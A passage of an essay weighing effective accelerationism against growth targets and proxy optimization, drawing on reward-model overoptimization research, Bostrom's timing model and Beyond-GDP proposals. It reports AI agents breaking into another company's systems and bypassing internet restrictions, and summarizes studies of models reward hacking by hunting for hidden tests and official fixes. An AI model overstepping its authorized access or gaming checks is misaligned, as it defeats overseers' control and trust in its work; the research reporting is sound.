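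The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, makes a more careful case for speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

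(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it can be better to wait, and in Bostrom's basic model the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, m₁ is the rate with it, 1/1,400, and r is the speed at which research lowers the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch superintelligence once the risk is below about 19 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, they would wait about eight months, and starting from 50 percent, about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it falls to 3.4 percent, because each further year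 of waiting lowers the risk so much.

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward AI of this kind and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He favors this timing because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret programs or become permanent.

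All of this counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce extinction risk. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out that analysis for length and that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. The paper therefore can't show that haste is best overall, and he doesn't claim that it does.

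The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides about his own operation, while a few companies would decide for eight billion people, many of whom might want to wait. Bostrom's models imply that the old and the sick should usually want to launch earlier than the young and the healthy, but some older people disagree. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and hopes to reach 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

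### Pauses in 2026

AI developers faced a version of this choice in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

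On September 20 an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved Astra's successor, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests.

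None of this was visible in OpenAI's revenue growth. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, up from a reported $40 billion or so in August, though these figures are uncertain.

Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 3,400 would have made the first pause worthwhile, even if all progress against death had stopped for those two weeks. Nobody knows whether the pause lowered it that much, since the pauses followed specific security failures and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much pausing reduced any larger risk.

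In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two steps need rivals to agree. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. A company can believe that a pause would do the world more good than harm and still refuse to pause alone.

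### Surviving and flourishing

People could avoid extinction and still live badly. Jones assumes that all survivors share equally in the growth, but that could be far from true. In the twenty-year example of automation, output rises 6.7-fold while total wages fall by a third. With γ at 2, average welfare falls by about 11 percent, even though nobody dies. By Jones's formula, that is as bad as an 11 percent chance of extinction at the start.

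The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader version of this point in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organization Forethought. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future would be if it did, as a share of the best feasible future. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a typical surviving future achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 8 percent. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10 percent, while making surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

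That ratio depends on the 10 percent figure. If a typical surviving future achieved 90 percent of what is possible, preventing extinction would add 18 percentage points and improving the future would add 8. MacAskill expects most futures to fall far short because a single lasting moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that can suffer, could keep even a rich civilization from achieving most of what it could. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good a life can get, as Jones's formula with γ at 2 implies, would put an ordinary prosperous future much closer to the best possible one.

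Both would still have to account for what the survivors' lives were like. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe to include any complete and permanent loss of human welfare, whether or not people go extinct. A world with 45 times today's output could therefore be a catastrophe by their definition and still be a success by Verdon's standard, which doesn't require any people.

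## What AI systems trained on proxies show, and whether an economy resembles them

No society has pushed output or energy use as far as it would go, so history can't show what would happen to people if one did. AI developers run small experiments of this kind all the time. They train a system to score as high as possible on a measurable stand-in for what people want, then check whether people got what they wanted.

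### A chatbot and its judge

Training a chatbot takes far more feedback than people have time to give. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use their choices to train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers can optimize a model against a proxy before it backfires. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They had this gold model judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3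 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the chatbot from its starting point, they used the KL divergence. It is zero if the old and new versions give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new version favors answers the old one would rarely have given. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in the gold score is

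R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how fast the damage builds up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the chatbot is worse than it was before anyone optimized it, even though its proxy score keeps rising.

These values of α and β are only round numbers. Reaching d = 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, while Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Smaller reward models have a larger β, so the curve peaks sooner. If β were 0.25, the peak would come at about the best of 150. The shape of the curve is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

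Reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot by trial and error to produce whatever scores well, gives a slightly different curve that also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

If a reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with higher scores would always have raised the gold score, at least a little. The gold score fell, so the errors must be more harmful than that. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, which occurs when the reward model scores answers unlike any in its training data.

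They also found, more encouragingly, that larger reward models and more data both improved the outcome, and that a chatbot five times as large didn't overoptimize any more than the smaller one. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point only made it stop earlier on the same curve. An accelerationist could reasonably conclude that going slower achieves little by itself. According to their formula, retraining the reward model on fresh judgments along the way should help more, though they didn't test this.

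How much optimization is safe depends on how much the developer knows about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K is larger than about log M, further optimization can't help and may do harm. Doubling the gain takes four times the logarithm, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. This formula comes from a model with normally distributed rewards, so it wouldn't apply directly to an economy. But it does suggest that anyone who wants to push a growth target much harder should first learn much more about what growth does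 to people.

In both experiments, an AI model stood in for people, so neither could show whether people's ratings match their interests. People may prefer an answer that flatters them, just as they may buy things that make them worse off.

### What happens to things the target leaves out

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this problem. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another. She gives a robot a target that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the target as far as it can.

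If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target, and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

The result may still be tolerable, if the lowest possible value isn't very bad. But welfare will fall below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

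1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, for every level of welfare, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Diminishing returns tend to produce this.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content, but their formulas also apply to a toy economy. Suppose people care equally about goods, services, leisure and clean air, and welfare is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. A planner maximizes output, which is goods plus services.

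| | Goods | Services | Leisure | Clean air | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximum output | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People become better off as output rises fivefold, but a further 41 percent increase leaves them worse off than they were at the start. An economist who saw only the first stage would conclude that output and welfare rise together.

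Accelerationists can reply that technology relaxes the limits on production. If it doubled the amount of everything the economy could produce, maximum output would give a welfare of 28, higher than the best balance today. A better balance would give 40, but people would still have gained from the planner's narrow target. This reply fails if the target leaves out something that people need and no quantity of goods can replace, such as breathable air.

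The theorem also assumes that omitted attributes compete with the target for resources. Health often doesn't, because healthy workers produce more, so a planner maximizing human workers' output would keep them fairly healthy. If machines did the work, the planner would lose that reason to spend on people's health.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can be avoided. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in the target is a real gain. Strict pollution limits do something like this. The person can also revise the target regularly, so that it always includes the attributes she currently cares about most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions.

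The speed limit is a problem for accelerationists. If a country's laws stay suitable until output has grown by 15 percent, legislators have seven years to revise them at 2 percent annual growth, but less than 18 months at 10 percent.

### Cheating on hard problems

Gao and colleagues thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. Developers have since trained much more capable systems, often on tasks that a computer can check. For example, they might ask an AI agent to fix a bug and reward it if the program then passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. Scoring well without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

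In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning was associated with much higher rates. In 72 percent of the cases of cheating, the model gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in its written reasoning, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 88 percent without reducing the models' success at their tasks.

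*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural consequence of having capable models optimize proxies, so better training methods alone may not remove it. Thaman's results suggest that better supervision can still prevent most of it, at least on ordinary tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

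*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that models cheated mostly on the hardest problems. Gui gave models unfamiliar programming problems in an environment where they couldn't get the answers, and nearly every model looked for them anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the stored data behind that history, then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments where such searches had worked.

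People with targets may behave similarly. A target does little harm while honest work is the easiest way to hit it, but cheating becomes more attractive as honest gains get harder to find. Martinez found that autocracies exaggerate their growth more in years when it is low, which fits this pattern. If people do behave this way, growth targets would be most dangerous in rich countries that have already made the easy improvements.

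Cheating also makes AI progress harder to measure. In June 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated how long skilled people would need for tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure anything above about 16 hours. But a 24-fold range is a good reason to be careful with any chart of AI capabilities that doesn't explain how its makers scored cheating.

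### The economic alignment problem

The alignment problem is AI researchers' term for the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economies have the same problem, and that AI built in an economy devoted to growth will inherit it. The paper criticizes effective accelerationism by name, mainly for its "blind faith in markets to guide technological development".

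They overstate their argument when they write that developing advanced AI in such an economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". AI companies train models on ratings and tests, and none is known to use GDP as the reward. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Companies that need revenue will build and sell whatever brings it in, so their AI systems will tend to serve people where doing so is profitable.

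O'Neill and colleagues offer some evidence about what a focus on revenue might leave out. They compared how satisfying and meaningful workers found 417 occupations with how exposed each was to automation. By estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were mostly ones people disliked. With estimates from 2023, which cover AI that can write and converse, the pattern weakened or even reversed. An employer who automates a teacher's job saves her wages whether or not she liked the work. But exposure to automation doesn't mean that a job will disappear, and AI might take over only the parts of teaching that teachers dislike.

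They expect AI to be much less dangerous in an economy that aims at having enough of everything rather than maximizing anything. Such an economy would remove some commercial pressure to rush. But countries also race to develop AI because they fear each other's armies, and that fear doesn't depend on whether they want economic growth.

### Where an economy differs from a chatbot

Verdon also compares economies to AI systems but draws the opposite conclusion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described companies as superintelligences made of people and technology, and said economic exchange already aligns them. His case is reasonable, because a market economy has several ways of correcting itself that a chatbot in training lacks.

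Nobody in a market economy maximizes GDP. Firms pursue profits, households pursue their own ends, and statisticians add up the results afterward. The chatbots in Gao and colleagues' experiment faced a single fixed judge, while a firm's customers can change their minds with every purchase. Accelerationists are right to prefer markets to Soviet planning, which was more like the experiment. Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output by weight.

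But profit is a proxy too, and firms optimize it hard. Harm that has no price is missing from every firm's accounts, so the resulting mistakes about what is good for people all push in the same direction. If each firm's mistakes were independent, many would cancel out.

Prices often play the role that a person revising the target plays in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. When bread, or anything else people own and sell, becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms have a reason to make more of it. Prices don't protect the air near a power plant, because nobody can charge the plant for using it. Air quality is therefore an attribute omitted from the target, and economists call the damage to it an externality.

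Competition helps when customers can see what is wrong with a product, because they can switch to a rival, but it can make matters worse when the harm falls on someone else. A potter who paid $15 per statue for a smoke filter could lose customers to a potter who charged less by letting the smoke reach the neighbors.

People also bring their own values to work. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contrasts them with AI agents, which have no inherent values and whose goals can diverge from ours because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts between people are incomplete too, but laws and customs fill the gaps. A gardener wouldn't poison the neighbor's dog for digging up the flowerbeds, even though his contract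 doesn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill such gaps as people do. Until researchers succeed, replacing employees with AI agents would remove some of this protection.

Finally, voters and courts can change the rules when markets do harm, but they are often slow. The number of xAI's turbines in Mississippi had more than doubled before a judge ruled that the NAACP's lawsuit over them could go ahead.

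### Which corrections accelerationists would weaken

Verdon wants to strengthen some of these corrections. He supports open-source AI so that no company gets too far ahead of the others, and he considers an alliance between government and a few AI companies one of the greatest dangers. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want proof that a product is reliable.

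These measures mostly protect customers. A customer has little reason to pay for an audit of what a product does to strangers. Liability can help strangers, but only if they can prove who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. It works poorly for pollution that slightly raises millions of people's risk of illness, and not at all for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

For harms like these, people need rules made in advance, and effective accelerationists mostly oppose such rules. Verdon opposes them because he thinks the largest companies will write them to keep out competitors. That does happen, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave it out of their model. The person in their model knows what she wants and changes the robot's target herself, while real legislators have to deal with lobbyists and may not know what people want.

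*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) identifies this kind of gap as a reason for caution about simple models. The paper studies the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. It lists conditions a model must meet to be informative about the usual argument for the hypothesis. For example, a model shouldn't treat happiness as a ready-made number, and any limits on the optimizer should be part of the world it acts on, where it might be able to undo them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model meets neither condition. It explains how an incomplete target can do harm, but we can't use it to judge how likely a real economy is to cause such harm, or whether real institutions would stop it.

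Verdon's worry about captured regulators is a good argument against licenses that only large companies can afford, but a weak one against a pollution charge that every company pays at the same rate. If rules are hard to get right, legislators need more time to correct them, and accelerationists would give them less. AI might make it cheaper to monitor companies and draft laws, but elections and trials would still take time.

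### Verdon's objection to happiness as a target

Verdon argues that aiming at happiness would be worse than aiming at growth. He told Fridman that effective altruists' measure, pleasure minus suffering, has "spurious minima", meaning ways to score well that achieve nothing worthwhile. His main example is wireheading, in which he includes endless scrolling on TikTok.

He is right that happiness would be a dangerous target for a powerful optimizer. A government that had to raise its citizens' average answer on a happiness survey could drug them, or punish those who gave low answers. An AI system told to maximize a brain signal might do something worse. But the same is true of any simple target. Running heaters in the desert to meet an energy quota would be as pointless as the bliss device and, unlike the device, would give no one pleasure.

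Whether wireheading counts as cheating also depends on what welfare is. Only a hedonist has to accept that the wireheaded man on the sofa has achieved the goal. Horror at his life is a reason to reject hedonism, but not a reason to stop aiming at welfare.

Verdon objects that wireheading leads to "decay and death" in the long run. A hedonist would object too, because the hedonist measure, as Verdon describes it, counts how good people feel "and for how much time", so a device that killed its users early would score badly. Verdon also dismisses efforts to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp as "not that productive". That assumes production is the right standard, which is what he is trying to prove. Whether such efforts are worthwhile depends mainly on whether shrimp suffer.

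A growth target doesn't prevent wireheading either. Companies competing for revenue built the apps Verdon complains about, and both GDP and energy use can rise when students scroll through an app they wish didn't exist.

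## Ways to constrain or replace the growth target

AI developers who worry about a flawed target have three remedies. They can add what the target leaves out, for instance by training the reward model on more kinds of judgment. They can limit how strongly the system is optimized for the target, by penalizing differences from the starting model or by stopping training early. They can also revise the target as they learn more.

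Four proposals apply similar remedies to an economy. The economist Tyler Cowen would keep growth as the aim but count more things as growth. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would steer growth toward technology that protects people. A United Nations expert group would publish 31 indicators alongside GDP. Post-growth economists would have rich countries aim to produce enough instead of as much as possible.

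| | Adds omitted goods | Limits the push | Provides for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Leisure, housework, environment | Only where rights are at stake | Not specified |
| Buterin | Safety from attack | In an emergency | Indirectly, by buying time |
| UN expert group | Health, equality, trust and others | No | Regular expert review |
| Post-growth economists | Basic needs, limits on environmental damage | Yes, with resource caps | Public deliberation |

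### Cowen's Wealth Plus

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that a society should maximize the sustainable growth of Wealth Plus, his term for GDP plus the value of leisure, household work and the environment. The neighbors who paid each other to look after their children would no longer raise the total, because it already counted the care when it was unpaid.

Cowen cares about the growth rate because growth compounds. After a century, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is 7.2 times its original size, while one growing at 1 percent is 2.7 times. He weighs the welfare of future people about as heavily as that of people alive now, so he thinks few one-time gains are worth a permanently lower rate. He would redistribute income only as far as this helps long-run growth. But he also wants growth to last, and treats the stability of civilization as a central concern. He should therefore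 be much less willing to accept a yearly risk of extinction than a planner who maximizes expected output, though he offers no rule for trading growth against safety.

Wealth Plus also needs prices for things nobody sells. Suppose a reform leads the average worker to work 200 more hours a year for $4,000 more pay. If an hour of leisure is worth $15, the worker gains $1,000, but if it is worth $30, the worker loses $2,000. No statistical office publishes Wealth Plus, and a government that wanted the reform could choose to value leisure at $15.

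Cowen puts human rights above growth and treats them as nearly absolute. These rights resemble the rule in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that a robot must leave certain things unchanged, and they would have forbidden Soviet planners to starve peasants for the sake of steel. They work less well against small risks spread over many people. If a one-in-a-million risk of death from smoke violates a right, nobody may run a power plant, but if it doesn't, rights don't protect the neighbors from it. Replacing a worker with a cheaper machine doesn't violate the worker's rights either, as most people understand them. Wealth Plus corrects some of GDP's worst omissions, but even with these rights in place, optimizing it hard can still harm people in ways it doesn't measure.

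### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin set out his alternative in *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, soon after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he thinks AI is different, because it could displace people as the most capable beings on Earth. He proposes speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, early detection of new viruses, and secure software. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

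He expects such technologies to protect freedom too. When people can easily defend themselves, they have less need for a powerful ruler to keep them safe. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralized.

Better defenses can reduce the risk of an epidemic even if AI makes attacks more frequent. If attackers make ten attempts a year to start an epidemic and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the yearly risk is about 10 percent. Suppose AI triples the number of attempts, but better defenses cut the chance of success to 0.2 percent. The risk falls to about 6 percent. Without the better defenses, it would rise to 26 percent. This is the reverse of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, in which only the dangerous technology sped up.

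Defensive technologies are often hard to identify. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and attackers need only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. Markets also supply too little defense, because a café owner who filters the air pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Buterin wants public and charitable funding to make up the difference.

Critics asked what d/acc could do if superintelligence arrived within a few years. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep working. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so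 no government could exempt its own.

This is an emergency form of early stopping, which did little by itself in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Buterin wants to use the time to build defenses.

In July 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that in the scenario the power to attack grows enormously while defenses stay weak, even though a world that can cure cancer should also be good at stopping viruses. He still favored slowing AI down. His objection is reasonable if people control the defenses, but much weaker if the same AI systems run them.

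Defensive technology also does little about harms that involve no attacker, such as when the machine owners outbid Ana for a kitchen. Buterin's preference for decentralization might help by keeping a few companies or governments from owning most of the machines, but he has no detailed plan for how people would earn a living.

### The United Nations dashboard

In 2024, UN member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. After a year of work, the fourteen experts in the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators in *Counting What Counts* (2026).

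| Component | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, fine particles in city air |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Gini index, wealth share of the richest 1 percent |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, stocks of land, water and soil |

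The group wanted indicators that were relevant to policy, easy to understand and based on agreed international methods. It preferred those that governments in much of the world already collect, and took close to half from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. It included only outcomes, so a country gets credit for children who can read but not for spending on schools. It added a few measures with thinner data, such as loneliness, because it thought these subjects were too important to omit.

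The dashboard would have shown much of what Equatorial Guinea's income figures left out, such as poor health and unsafe water. But none of the 31 indicators measures the chance of a catastrophe. The indicator for conflict deaths, for example, rises only after a war has started. The group admits that resilience is "notoriously difficult to measure". Several of the indicators also lag by two to four years, while governments publish GDP every quarter.

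A dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall when health improves and air quality worsens. The group discussed headline numbers that would combine several indicators but couldn't agree on one. One candidate adjusts household income for inequality. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a simple way to do this, which is to multiply average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. A country with an average income of $40,000 and a Gini of 0.42 scores $23,200, less than the $25,200 for a country with an average income of $36,000 and a Gini of 0.30. The other candidate also deducts for shortfalls in health, clean air or other goods. Researchers have estimated how much income people would trade for a longer life, but nobody has good figures for many of the other goods.

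Critics have mostly focused on this gap. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed articles about the proposal and found several warning that policymakers may keep relying on GDP because it is a single number everyone knows. Others raised the concern that one number would again hide poverty and inequality, and some expressed doubt that governments could use 31 indicators. United Nations University says earlier alternatives to GDP often failed to influence decisions because they were so numerous and scattered.

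Governments disagreed about what to measure and whose data to use when they first discussed the proposal on May 7, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Pakistan's delegate complained that counting deaths in conflict was too narrow a measure of peace. Russia's delegate objected to subjective indicators, and China's wanted priority for objective ones and for data from the UN and governments. Martinez's evidence that autocracies inflate their official figures is a reason to resist giving government data priority. Governments may have less control over a survey firm that asks people whether they feel safe, at least where people can answer freely.

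A group of middle-income countries wanted the new indicators to influence who gets cheap loans and aid. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, replied that this shouldn't be the indicators' main purpose. Tying loans to the indicators would give them influence, but it would also reward governments for making their countries look worse off than they are.

AI developers face the same problem with the tests they hold back from training. A test shows whether a model has really improved only as long as nobody trains the model to pass it. Similarly, the dashboard would be most trustworthy when little depended on it, but officials would then have little reason to read it.

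Member states haven't adopted anything yet. More than 160 governments and organizations sent in comments over the summer, and their views remained divided on a headline number, according to a September summary (United Nations, 2026). On November 10, Spain and Malaysia, which now lead the talks, set out a plan for consultations and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

Some countries have already started. Mexican officials told a United Nations meeting in July that they had linked 21 of the 31 indicators to national institutions that could supply them. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reports that Indonesia, Trinidad and Tobago, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia are taking part in a project to assess what data they have and draw up national plans. These steps prepare governments to measure welfare, but they do not yet show that the dashboard has changed any government's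 decisions.

The group doesn't call for slower growth. Its co-chair Kaushik Basu said in a statement that the United Nations (2026) released with the proposal that moving beyond GDP "does not mean eschewing economic growth". An accelerationist could accept all 31 indicators and expect growth to improve them.

### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand has tested whether indicators like these change what governments do. In 2019 its Labour-led government set priorities for its Wellbeing Budget using a Treasury framework that covered health, housing, the environment, social ties and other parts of life. Ministers who wanted new money had to explain how their plans would serve those priorities. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP cites New Zealand's wellbeing budgets as evidence that measures of well-being last once governments build them into routine work, but it doesn't compare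 the spending decisions with those the government would otherwise have made.

The best-known decision was to spend NZ$1.9 billion on mental health. Ministers would probably have spent much of that money anyway, because Labour had campaigned on mental health in 2017 and a government inquiry had called for a big expansion of services months before the budget. The framework may still have helped them defend spending such a large sum on a problem that barely shows up in GDP.

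The new procedure also applied mainly to new spending, which averaged about NZ$3.8 billion a year in that budget, or roughly 4 percent of central government spending. Most of the rest continued as before. The government still limited its debt to a set percentage of GDP.

The share of children in families that couldn't afford basic things fell from about 13 percent in 2018 to about 11 percent in 2022, but returned to about 13 percent by 2024. The pandemic and high inflation make it impossible to tell from these figures what the budgets achieved.

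New Zealand elected a new government in 2023, which dropped the word "wellbeing" from the title of its first budget. The indicators survived, and the country's delegate told the UN in May 2026 that it still uses such measures in long-term advice to policymakers. The wellbeing budgets seem to have changed how ministers justified their spending more than they changed the spending itself, and a later government could easily set them aside. A pollution charge would probably have changed more decisions, because companies have to pay it even if their managers ignore wellbeing indicators.

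### Aiming for enough

Post-growth economists want rich countries to give up GDP growth as a goal. O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximizing with satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined for settling on an option that is good enough. In their version, a country has to meet several minimum standards at once, and a surplus of one thing, such as television, can't make up for a shortage of another, such as safe water.

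One guide is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. The inner ring marks the minimum people need of basics such as food, health and education, and the outer ring marks how much damage the planet can take. A country should stay between the two rings.

In the toy economy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, limiting output can raise welfare. Maximum output gives a welfare of 14.1. If the planner stops at an output of 10 and leaves the remaining resources for leisure and clean air, welfare can reach 20, the highest possible. If technology then doubles what the economy can produce, keeping output at 10 would give a welfare of about 36, compared with 28 for maximum output and 40 for the best balance. So in this example, an outdated limit is worse than the best balance but still better than no limit. In a poor country where output is 2, a limit of 10 would have no effect.

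The planner in this example knows where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak of their curve because they had a gold score, but a government has only imperfect indicators such as those on the UN dashboard. The government would also have to use the freed resources well. A limit on output could leave people worse off if it led to unemployment instead of shorter working weeks. O'Neill and colleagues propose a job guarantee and shorter hours partly for this reason.

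Satisficing isn't automatically safe for a powerful AI system either. Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that an AI told to make at least a million paperclips might keep building better equipment to check its count, because it would use any amount of resources for a tiny gain in certainty. Someone still has to limit the resources the system may use.

O'Neill and colleagues would constrain economic growth by capping energy and material use. They favor caps because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a product cheaper and people then use more of it. A cap on the total prevents that increase. They also suggest compute budgets for AI, but these would need frequent revision. By their own figures, the smallest model that can do a given difficult task halves in size every three months. A limit on model size that was strict in January would allow much more capable systems by December.

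### Whether caps would hurt the poor

Growth economists object that limits on growth would keep poor people poor. Pritchett's evidence that countries need high output to meet basic needs is a strong argument against capping growth in poor countries.

O'Neill and colleagues can reply that post-growth is meant for rich countries. Jackson's conclusion that the world already uses enough energy for everyone, at least in principle, partly supports them. But if world energy use were capped at its 2018 total, an equal share would be 79 gigajoules per person. Americans would have to cut their use by 72 percent to reach that level, and population growth would reduce the share to about 71 gigajoules by 2030.

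Caps in rich countries could still hurt people elsewhere. Clothing makes up more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's exports, so many workers in Dhaka would lose their jobs if Europeans and Americans bought fewer clothes. Poor countries also benefit from vaccines and machines that rich countries develop.

One remedy is to cap energy use by giving everyone in the world an equal permit and letting people sell what they don't need. Suppose each permit covers 75 gigajoules a year and unused allowance sells for $5 per gigajoule. Someone who uses 15 gigajoules could sell the other 60 for $300 a year, a large sum in a country like Malawi. The cap would help many of the poor directly, though they would have less to sell as their own energy use grew.

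Caps on energy use needn't hurt the poor if rich countries also pay people in poor countries, but caps without such payments might well hurt them. Voters in rich countries would have to accept both lower energy use and the payments, which very few have shown any willingness to do. Growth in poor countries doesn't depend on that generosity, which is a practical advantage even if growth would take longer to help.

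### The objection to top-down control

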